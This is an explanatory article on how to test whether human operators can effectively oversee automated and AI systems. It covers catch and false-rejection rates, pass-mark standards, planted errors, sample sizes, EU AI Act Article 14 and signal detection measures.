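# Measuring whether human operators can oversee automated systems: accuracy, reaction time and self-report

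## What an overseer does and what a measure must show

In human oversight of an automated system, a person called the operator watches the system, checks its output and steps in when it fails. Hospitals, welfare offices, airlines and police forces rely on operators to catch their software's mistakes, and lawmakers increasingly require them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking whether operators could do this job in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone asked the same about AI. A working group at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany called the subject "old human factors wine in a new bottle", according to the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

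Testers mainly use four measures. Accuracy covers which of the system's errors an operator catches and which correct outputs they wrongly reject. Reaction time is the time from the first visible sign of a failure to the operator's response. A recognition report is the operator's statement of whether they noticed a failure. An obviousness rating is a scaled judgement of how easy the failure was to see.

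### The steps of a check

Suppose a physician records a patient's heart with a digital stethoscope and software labels the recording "normal", but it contains a faint murmur between the first and second heart sounds, a possible sign of a leaking valve. To correct the error, the physician must complete four steps. First, the physician must notice the murmur, which is impossible without playing the recording. Second, the physician must recognise that the sound contradicts the label and is not just the stethoscope rubbing on a shirt. Third, the physician must decide whether to reject the label or let it stand, perhaps because the software has been right all week. Finally, the physician must intervene in time by correcting the record and ordering an ultrasound scan before the disease does damage.

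A failure at any step has the same visible result, a patient sent home with a clean record, but the remedy depends on which step failed. More training in heart sounds will not help a physician who heard the murmur but deferred to the machine.

Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. Seeing and recognising belong to monitoring, and the decision links them to the intervention. The seminar's working group on evaluation proposed scoring interventions separately, for instance by the time to resolution and by whether the operator followed the protocol. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of the same seminar, adds that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. A physician who overrules a correct label and sends a healthy patient for a scan has therefore also failed at oversight. The framework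 also allows several people to share oversight. If a nurse listens and a cardiologist decides, a score for either one measures only part of the oversight.

The table sets the four measures against the steps.

| Measure | Steps it touches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The joint result of seeing, recognising and deciding | Which step broke down, and whether a rejection came in time |
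| Reaction time | The combined duration of the steps up to the response | Whether the response was right; operators who never respond have no time to record |
| Recognition report | Seeing and recognising, as the operator remembers or describes them | Whether the operator acted; whether the statement is true |
| Obviousness rating | The strength of the cue that the operator had to see | Anything a particular operator did about it |

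A tester can use reaction time to assess the last step only if they also know the time budget, which runs from the first visible sign of a failure until it is too late to prevent the harm. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for AI supervision, gives the example of a device that misreads a patient's blood, so that the AI proposes a wrong dose of insulin. Here the budget ends when the patient injects. A doctor who objects after ten minutes is in time if the patient injects after an hour, but too late if the patient injects after five minutes.

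### The four outcomes of a check

To score any of this, the tester needs a ground truth, which is the answer counted as correct, established independently of the system and the operator. For the heart recording, it might be a cardiologist's reading of an ultrasound scan. Each check can then be scored as one of four outcomes. Suppose the software labels 100 recordings and gets 10 wrong.

| | Physician rejects the label | Physician accepts the label |
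|---|---|---|
| **Label wrong (10)** | Error caught: 8 | Error missed: 2 |
| **Label correct (90)** | Correct output rejected: 9 | Correct output accepted: 81 |

The catch rate is the share of system errors that the operator detects and rejects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly rejects, here 9 of 90, or 10%. In detection research, these are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A tester needs both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models took the operator's place, explains its scoring with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. An overseer with those rates catches almost every error but also rejects more than half of the correct outputs. Two further quantities can be used to separate skill from readiness to object. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells faulty outputs from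 correct ones, and criterion measures how readily the operator rejects outputs in general.

Some tasks have no ground truth of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that whether a phrase is toxic depends on the person or community it affects, and that operators then need written criteria for a good decision. A tester can still fill in the table, but "error caught" will mean agreement with those criteria, so the score can be no better than the criteria.

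### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it reflects what people use it to judge. It is reliable if it gives the same operator a similar score when the tester repeats it. A measure can be reliable without being valid.

The rate at which operators agree with a system is a valid measure of how often they depart from its recommendations. It is a poor measure of whether they catch the system's mistakes, even though it might well hold steady from year to year. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the algorithm erred in 5% of cases, officers who overrode exactly those cases would reach 95% agreement through perfect oversight. If it erred in 20%, officers who overrode only 5 cases in every 100 would have let through at least 15 of the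 20 errors.

The reliability of a test depends largely on how many errors it contains. Suppose an operator who catches 70% of errors in the long run takes a test with ten planted errors, which are failures the tester inserts deliberately so that the right response is known. If each catch is independent of the others, the operator will catch five or fewer about one time in seven by chance, and nine or more about as often. A ranking of operators based on a single test of this size therefore depends to a considerable degree on luck. An unreliable score also cannot be a valid guide to an individual's ability, since most of its variation has nothing to do with that ability.

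A measure is valid only for a particular use. Reaction time in a simulator may be a good measure of how fast an operator responds there, but a doubtful measure of their speed on a night shift. This matters for much of the published evidence because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies in the field mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which stand in for the outcome of interest.

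### Conditions that the scores reach, and conditions that they do not

Effective oversight requires more than checking outputs well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) propose that an operator is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) restate these in plain terms in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Causal power means being able to intervene and reduce the risk. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, and so not exhausted or drunk. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

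The "if" is a strong claim, because a rested, well-trained and conscientious physician with full authority can still fail to hear a faint murmur. Someone has to measure whether the operator catches faults, however epistemic access is defined. If it includes actually noticing the fault, nobody can establish it without a test. Otherwise, the conditions describe an operator who is well placed to oversee but whose catch rate is still unknown.

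Accuracy bears most directly on epistemic access. An operator who catches most planted errors and rejects few correct outputs evidently had the knowledge and information to tell them apart, at least for errors of that kind. A poor score is harder to interpret, because an operator with the same knowledge and information may still score poorly when tired or indifferent.

A test mostly cannot measure an operator's causal power, because the tester supplies it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it. Those same advisers might have an excellent catch rate in a test that left them free to reject results. Reaction time does bear on causal power in one respect, because an operator cannot prevent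 harm if the time available is shorter than any human response, whatever their formal authority.

A behavioural test can measure an operator's self-control only if it lasts long enough, under working conditions, for that self-control to fail. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Few people would do that in a half-hour test with an experimenter beside them.

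Intentions are the hardest to measure. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax and welfare records and sent out debt notices. Its staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to overrule the system, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review. A test can miss this problem because people who know they are being tested have good reason to try. A tester can learn something about intentions by giving participants a competing motive to choose the wrong answer. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system built to reduce bias, and others from a system without that aim. The participants showed no preference for the fair recommendations and tended to put the company's interests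 ahead of fairness. This behavioural evidence about intentions came from an experiment designed to find it, and an ordinary catch rate would not have revealed it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page places the main duty on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose operators with the necessary competence, training and authority.

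Article 14 thus requires that operators be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be free to disregard or override an output, and able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The list follows the steps of a check fairly closely, from noticing an anomaly to stopping the machine. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so a tester would have to score the pair. There are some exceptions for police and border work.

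The article sets no minimum catch rate or maximum reaction time. It requires only that oversight be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Its wording on automation bias, for example, leaves open whether to assess operators by a quiz or by their catch rate. The results could conflict, because an operator can explain the bias correctly and still approve faulty outputs.

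As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already cover. Lawmakers postponed both dates in a 2026 amendment, partly because the technical standards were late. These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

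Their standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), dates the draft to 7 August 2026 and the end of public comment to 7 October. DIN's table of contents includes clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias, which is separate from the clause on awareness of it. If these clauses survive, the standard will come much closer to measurement than the law does. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft in April 2025, with further rounds of review to come. It would not by itself bring the presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards confer.

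### Checklists and empirical tests

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect methods for auditing a company's compliance with Article 14 to fall on a continuum, from checklists based on the article to empirical tests of whether oversight works in the setting where people will use the system. A checklist is simple and cheap, but a company may satisfy it without reducing any risk. An empirical test addresses the risk directly but requires expertise in experiments and user studies.

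The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) shows both the use and the weakness of checklists. The EDPS offers it for self-assessment and states that it is not a formal compliance tool. Several items concern measurement: a defined error-detection rate, operators' average reaction time, regular planted anomalies with a record of speed and accuracy, and periodic tests of operators without the system's help. An organisation whose operators catch only 20% of errors could still tick all of these boxes, because they cover whether it measures performance, not how well operators perform. Other items cover conditions that a catch rate does not measure: whether the job description explicitly permits overrides, whether operators can stop the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether each shift has a maximum workload. These conditions bear on causal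 power and self-control, and an auditor can check them with documents and interviews. It seems sensible to use a checklist for operators' authority and working conditions, but to require a test of whether they catch errors.

Materials and people account for most of a test's cost. In a set of design workshops, Faas and colleagues had experts in psychology and computer science check an AI's grading of student answers. The researchers needed real course questions, sample solutions, two sets of 41 answers with AI-assigned points, and participants who knew the subject. The participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer, and those who tried to check every test found the approach ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were for studying interface design, whereas a test for certifying overseers would also need a defensible ground truth for each answer and enough errors for a stable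 score.

It would also need a pass mark. The legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded that setting any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, which legal criteria alone cannot settle. An experiment can establish that physicians catch 80% of wrong heart-sound labels, but someone still has to decide whether missing the other 20% is acceptable and what to compare that rate with.

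## Setting the pass mark and planting the errors

Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two standards for testing an overseen system. The system-alone standard requires the operator and the system together to perform better than the system without an operator. The unassisted standard requires them to perform no worse than the operator without the system.

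### Two standards and two baselines

A team can pass either standard and fail the other. The table gives invented figures for two clinics that use heart-sound software. The score is the share of recordings that end up with the right label.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 92% | 70% |
| Physicians unassisted | 80% | 85% |
| Physicians with the software | 88% | 78% |
| System-alone standard | Fail | Pass |
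| Unassisted standard | Pass | Fail |

The physicians in Clinic A do better with the software than without it, but the software alone would have got 92% right. They lower its accuracy because they overrule more correct labels than they fix wrong ones. In Clinic B, the physicians fix some of the software's mistakes but accept others that they would not have made themselves, and their patients would have been better off if the clinic had never bought it. Finding this out requires measuring the accuracy of the physicians alone and the software alone, as well as the teams' scores of 88% in Clinic A and 78% in Clinic B.

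The physician in the earlier worked example, who caught 8 of 10 wrong labels and rejected 9 of 90 correct ones, turns out to be a narrow failure. If every rejection flips the label, the clinic ends up with 89 correct labels in 100, and the software alone had 90. An 80% catch rate sounds respectable, yet on this count it is slightly worse than no oversight at all. Correct outputs outnumber errors nine to one, so even a modest false-rejection rate can cancel a high catch rate. With two possible labels and an error prevalence of *e*, the operator improves on the system only if

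*e* × catch rate > (1 − *e*) × false-rejection rate.

If 10% of the machine's choices are wrong and operators catch 80% of those errors, they have to reject fewer than 8.9% of its correct choices, or they will overturn more correct choices than wrong ones. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) warns that evaluations often ignore the possibility that a person will overturn a correct machine choice.

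This sum treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the clinic decides that leaving a wrong label in place is five times as bad as overturning a correct one. The software alone then scores 10 × 5 = 50 penalty points per 100 recordings, and the software with the physician scores 2 × 5 + 9 = 19, so the same physician now passes easily. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes effective oversight as reducing both the occurrence and the severity of harms, which favours weights of this kind over a plain count. The tester should set the weights before seeing any results, since different weights can turn a fail into a pass.

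Which standard to apply depends on the decision the test will inform. A hospital considering the software should look first at the unassisted standard, because its alternative is its current practice. If the software is already running and the question is whether a human overseer reduces its risks, the system-alone standard applies. Either standard gets easier to pass when its baseline, the unassisted operators or the system, performs worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also describes a stricter goal, synergy, in which the human and the AI together outperform either alone. Clinic A would need more than 92% to meet it. This goal may ask too much when the system is very accurate. If the software is right 99% of the time, an operator can add at most one percentage point, and few tests could detect a gain that small.

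System accuracy is the easier baseline to measure. The tester scores the system's outputs against the ground truth on the same cases that the operators see. The developer's published accuracy can't be used instead, because it comes from other cases. Measuring the operators' unassisted accuracy takes more work, because they have to do the task with the outputs hidden, and having already heard a recording would affect how they judge it a second time. One solution is to divide the cases into two matched sets. Half the operators judge the first set unassisted and the second with the system's outputs, and the other half do the reverse.

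Testers should measure how operators perform unassisted, because even an accurate system may not help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement in their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Information about the patient's context did help them. "Unassisted" should therefore mean without the system's output but with everything else that operators have at work. A tester who withholds the patient's history risks setting the baseline too low and making the software look more useful than it is.

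### Where the errors come from

The ground truth for a test can come from a better instrument, such as the ultrasound scan for heart sounds. With historical cases, the tester can look up what happened next. Experts can also go through outputs and mark the mistakes. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this for faulty reasoning and published the annotated errors for research on oversight. If the annotations locate the mistake, the tester can also check whether an operator who rejected an output found the actual flaw or objected to something harmless.

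The tester can also construct the case so that the answer follows from it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave Greek teachers a student exercise with five elements, each already marked correct or incorrect. Anyone could work out that an exercise with four correct elements deserved 8 out of 10. Some teachers might still dispute that benchmark, since several wrote in their closing comments that grading should allow for illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The researchers checked that their results held if the fair grade was a point higher or lower.

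Errors can be natural, meaning that the system made them in ordinary use, or planted. Natural errors are the ones operators will face, but collecting them takes a lot of work. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a tester needs about 500 outputs to get ten errors, and someone has to check all 500 independently. If the checker misses an error, that output counts as correct, and an operator who rejects it is scored as making a false rejection.

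Planting errors ensures that a test contains enough of them, but the planted errors may be unrealistic. A hand-made error may be cruder than anything the system would produce, or may carry traces of editing that operators learn to recognise. Goulas and colleagues had three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist construct plausible human grading errors. They also had ChatGPT-4o grade the exercises and compared its mistakes with the constructed ones. Testers can also make harmless edits to some correct outputs, so that signs of editing don't give the errors away.

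A reasonable compromise is to collect errors the system has made, from its logs or from runs on old cases, and insert them at a chosen rate. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether operators catch planted and natural errors equally often, but the question matters less when the planted errors are ones the system made. Inserting them still makes errors more common than in everyday work, which can change how well people search. The tester also has to decide how hard the errors should be to spot, since a test full of obvious ones will overstate everyone's ability.

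### Testing with good, middling and poor outputs

The system's performance on the test cases matters as well as the number of errors. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) propose that evaluations should, at a minimum, measure people and AI together and use a range of challenging cases on which the AI's performance is strong, mediocre and poor. Their laboratory at Ohio State University has been developing this approach, called Joint Activity Testing, since 2020.

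The 462 participants in their experiment were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each played a nurse monitoring patients remotely and worked through ten historical cases. For each patient, they saw demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about an approaching emergency from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for those who were not. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that marked relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

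More accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), but performance fell by more than 100% when the algorithm was most wrong. Both percentages are relative to participants' performance without AI. The score could fall by more than 100% because it came from ratings on a scale rather than the share of correct answers.

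When a prediction was bad, the annotations pointed to data that did not support it, but they had very little influence on people. Rayo reported that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Testers therefore need to check whether an explanation feature protects people instead of assuming that it does.

A single average would have hidden most of this. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that accurate predictions raise performance by 55%, misleading ones lower it by 100%, and one prediction in five is misleading. If these percentages can simply be averaged, the result is a gain of 24%, and the software looks like a success. It would look even better if the test included fewer misleading cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* makes the same objection to average performance as a metric, arguing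 that frequent small benefits can come with rare catastrophes. A report should therefore give separate scores for cases where the system did well and where it did badly, each next to the baseline for those same cases.

The experiment has its own limits as a model. Most participants were students, and they only had to rate their concern, not call a doctor or overrule anything. The ten cases covered the whole range of AI performance, so the AI performed badly in only a few of them, and the size of the collapse may depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

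### What to compare the operators with

Testers can measure how an AI's output affects people's work by hiding it from some participants. To learn whether people treat an AI's mistakes differently from anyone else's, testers instead have to keep the output the same and change only its apparent source, as Goulas and colleagues did.

In the experiment, 1,339 teachers each saw one exercise that already had an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. About half saw work that deserved 8, so the grade was too harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. Within each group, the researchers randomly told some teachers that a human colleague had set the grade and others that an algorithm had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought was right. The researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one, so a full correction scored zero and leaving the 5 in place scored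 three.

Teachers were randomly assigned to one of the two labels, and the exercise, the error and the checklist of correct elements were the same under both, so a difference between the groups can only come from what teachers believed about the source. Because the checklist also made the fair grade easy to infer, such a difference mainly reflects reluctance to overrule the source, which Goulas and colleagues call source-based deference. The experiment studies the decision step of a check by making the noticing and recognising steps as easy as possible.

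With the harsh grade, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had set the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an algorithm had. The raw difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the figure for the human label. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and other differences, it was 0.30 points, or 22%. With the lenient grade, the label made no clear difference (adjusted estimate −0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes an effect as large as the harsh one, so the lack of deference to lenient AI grades is not well established, although an analysis combining both scenarios did find a significant difference between them.

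The paper's explanation is harder to accept. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as more competent, yet they report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios. The researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and they call this part of the analysis suggestive.

These figures are average distances, so they don't give a catch rate. An average of about 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers left the grade alone and half corrected it fully, or that everybody moved it halfway. The experiment also couldn't show whether the teachers were good overseers. No group saw a correct grade, so there is no false-rejection rate, and a teacher who distrusts every suggestion would have scored perfectly. No group saw the same exercise without a grade, so there is no unassisted baseline. The teachers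 comfortably pass the system-alone standard, but only because the "system" was three points out every time.

Other designs fill these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment with school teachers, includes a control group that sees no AI suggestion and varies whether the suggestion is accurate. It could therefore measure whether teachers accept good advice as well as whether they reject bad advice. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) instead asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose and treat urinary tract infections on paper, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some physicians saw the signal as an AI prediction and others as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy. The first answers provide an unassisted baseline for each physician with little extra work. But people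 who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it straight away.

The choice of comparison changes the question. A human colleague is the natural comparison where AI takes over work people used to do, such as grading. For a physician who already relies on instruments, the dipstick is probably a better comparison.

### Telling operators what the job is

Operators also have to understand their task in the test, which is less simple than it sounds. Faas and colleagues ran their grading workshops with twelve people in four groups, all with experience of grading in the subject. The researchers told them that university regulations required a human to check whether the AI had assigned valid points and to identify possible errors. They left the method open and asked participants to think about different approaches.

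Most participants began by redoing the AI's job, grading every answer themselves and comparing their results with the AI's. One psychologist knew that the task was oversight but said that the format of the answers brought back old grading habits. On reflection, all four groups thought it more realistic to check a subset, but they suggested different ones: answers with zero or full points, unusual answers, or answers from students who would fail because of an overly strict grade. Some also mentioned the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

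The same person would get a different catch rate with each of these methods. Given the workshop's 82 answers and 20 minutes, an operator who regrades carefully at one minute per answer would read 20 answers and never reach the other 62. If the errors are evenly spread and the operator catches 90% of those in the answers they read, the overall catch rate is 22%. The operator's method, rather than poor judgement, causes the low score. Testers can separate coverage from skill by recording which outputs each operator opened.

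The instructions should therefore state whether operators should check everything or choose what to check, whether they should correct errors or only flag them, and how much each kind of error matters. One of the computer scientists thought that giving a student too many points did no harm, and that only overly strict grading was worth looking for. If the tester counts both kinds of error equally, this participant will appear to have missed errors that they deliberately ignored. The interface can also affect how much people check. Two groups left accept and reject buttons for individual tests out of their prototypes to avoid encouraging people to regrade everything.

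A sample of twelve is too small to show how common regrading is. But it occurred even though the participants were experienced graders who had been told in advance that they were overseers, so testers should at least run a small pilot and ask participants afterwards what they thought their task was.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose an operator catches all ten planted errors in a test. If the operator's true catch rate is *p* and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of a perfect score is *p*¹⁰. An operator with a true rate of 74% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten is therefore good evidence only that the true rate is above about 74%, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. If an operator catches all *n* planted errors, the bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

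The tester solves the formula for *n* to find how many errors a test needs. To show a catch rate above 95%, an operator must catch 59 out of 59 planted errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The next table gives the numbers for other targets and for a test that allows one miss.

| Catch rate to show | Errors needed with no miss | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
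| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A test that allows no misses fails many good operators. Someone who catches 99% of errors in the long run has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer. The correct outputs also add to the length. If 10% of outputs contain errors, a test with 59 errors has 590 outputs, which take almost ten hours to review at one minute each. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* makes the general point that most AI needs many test points, but people can run only a small number of cases.

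The arithmetic also assumes that the planted errors represent those the operator will face. Fifty-nine versions of the same loud murmur test little more than one version would, and an operator who catches them all may still miss every faint murmur.

Comparing a team with a baseline takes more trials than comparing it with a fixed pass mark, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose physicians are right 85% of the time unassisted and 90% with the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 680 independent judgements in each condition. A requirement that the team do no worse than unassisted physicians also needs a tolerance, because no finite test can rule out a very small loss in accuracy. The tester might decide in advance, for instance, to accept a loss of up to two percentage points.

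Most individual operators cannot be tested on this many errors, but groups can, so the tester should be clear about what the test certifies. To certify one operator, the tester has to give that operator all the errors. To certify an interface or a training course, the tester can pool results from many people. If 59 randomly chosen operators each catch one randomly chosen error, that is evidence that the average catch rate with this interface is above 95%, but it is no evidence about any particular operator. A group average of 90% could mean that everyone catches 90% of the errors, or that nine people in ten catch all of them and the tenth catches none, which matters to a hospital when the tenth person is on duty.

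Pooled judgements also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because answers from the same person resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If 20 operators check 10 errors each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. More operators would help with this, but they do not make up for a lack of variety in the cases. The 462 participants in the nursing experiment produced thousands of ratings, all about the same ten patients.

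### The first failure

Some failures matter because nobody expects them. A test with many planted errors mostly measures how operators perform when they saw the system fail ten minutes ago and are looking for the next error. An operator who has watched a system work without fault for months is in a different position.

An operator can meet a first, unexpected failure only once, because afterwards they know that the system can fail. Each person therefore supplies one result, a catch or a miss. By the formula above, one catch in one trial gives a lower bound of 0.05, so the tester can conclude only that the operator's catch rate for such failures is probably above 5%. No practical test can certify an individual's ability to catch first failures. Testing a group can still provide evidence, but showing a first-failure catch rate above 95% would take 59 people who have not met the failure before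 and who all catch it. If the developer then changes the interface, the tester needs 59 new people.

It makes sense to measure both the response to a first failure and the ordinary catch rate in each session. The tester begins with a run of correct outputs, long enough for operators to come to trust the system, then plants the first error and scores it separately. The remaining errors give the ordinary catch rate. It is hard to say how long the opening run should be, and an hour of it will not reproduce the effects of months of routine or a long shift. The teacher experiment came close to a first-failure test in one respect, since each teacher met a single wrong grade, but the teachers had not first seen a run of correct grades from the same source that could have made them less watchful.

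Surprise also conflicts with clear instructions. Operators who are told that the test contains errors will expect them, but those who are told nothing may not realise that checking is their job. A workable compromise is to describe the role fully, as an employer would, without mentioning the planted errors, and to explain the deception afterwards. In a small team, however, the first few participants may spoil the test for the rest by talking about it.

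The same limit applies to repeated testing. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* notes that it is still unclear how often organisations should re-evaluate their oversight. They can remeasure the ordinary catch rate as often as they can prepare new errors, but they can test each operator's response to a first failure only once, and after that they need new recruits.

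## Scoring accuracy by errors caught and correct outputs rejected

Overall accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct after the operator has approved or rejected them. It can be a poor measure of whether an operator is checking the outputs. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 950 right, and that rejecting an answer reverses it, so a "yes" becomes a "no". Operator A approves all 1,000 answers without reading them. Operator B reads them, catches 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly rejects 38 of the correct answers.

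| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 950 | 0 | 38 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% |
| False-rejection rate | 0% | 4% |
| Right answers at the end | 950 | 942 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.2% |

A scores higher than B, who overturned more right answers than wrong ones and so fails the system-alone standard. But A contributed nothing, and would still contribute nothing if the system began to fail. If the system's error rate rose to 20% and both operators kept the same catch and false-rejection rates, A would score 80.0% and B 88.8%.

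The ranking also depends on the assumption that a rejection reverses the answer. In many workplaces, a rejected output goes to a colleague or triggers another test. If that second look always gives the right answer, B's only remaining mistakes are the 20 missed errors, so accuracy rises to 98.0% but requires 68 extra checks. Where there are more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one does not identify the right one. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose, for example, still has to work out the correct dose. The tester therefore has to decide what follows a rejection before calculating accuracy, although the catch rate and the false-rejection rate do not depend on that decision.

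### Sensitivity and criterion

These two rates both depend on an operator's caution as well as skill. An operator who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors and also reject more correct outputs, without getting any better at telling them apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the percentage correct all reflect both skill and caution. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a way to measure the two separately.

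The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the operator, who rejects it when that suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap, because a correct label on a crackly heart recording can look odd and a subtle error can look fine. If suspicion follows bell curves (normal distributions) of the same width for correct and faulty outputs, two numbers determine how often the operator catches errors and rejects correct outputs. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Both are expressed in standard deviations, which measure the width of a bell curve.

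The tester can calculate both from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(4%) about −1.75. In Excel the function is NORMSINV. For Operator B, z(60%) is 0.25, so

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.00

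c = −½ (0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75.

A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the operator needs a lot of evidence before rejecting an output, and a negative c means they reject readily. B is fairly good at telling faulty outputs from correct ones but rather reluctant to reject them. Because the test contained only 50 errors, B's d′ is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.4.

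The next table keeps B's sensitivity at 2.00 and moves only the criterion. The last column is explained below.

| Criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs rejected, of 950 | Overall accuracy | Best criterion if a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 42 | 150 | 84.2% | 19 times a false rejection |
| 0.75 (Operator B) | 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 94.2% | about 4 times |
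| 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 16 | 6 | 96.0% | the same |

The operator has the same skill in all three rows. Accuracy goes up as the operator catches fewer errors, because correct outputs are so common that rejecting fewer outputs prevents more wrong rejections than it adds missed errors. An employer who rewarded accuracy would therefore encourage operators to let two-thirds of the errors through.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying signal detection theory to oversight. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and that researchers should study separately what affects sensitivity and what affects response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. They group the possible influences into features of the task, the system and the person.

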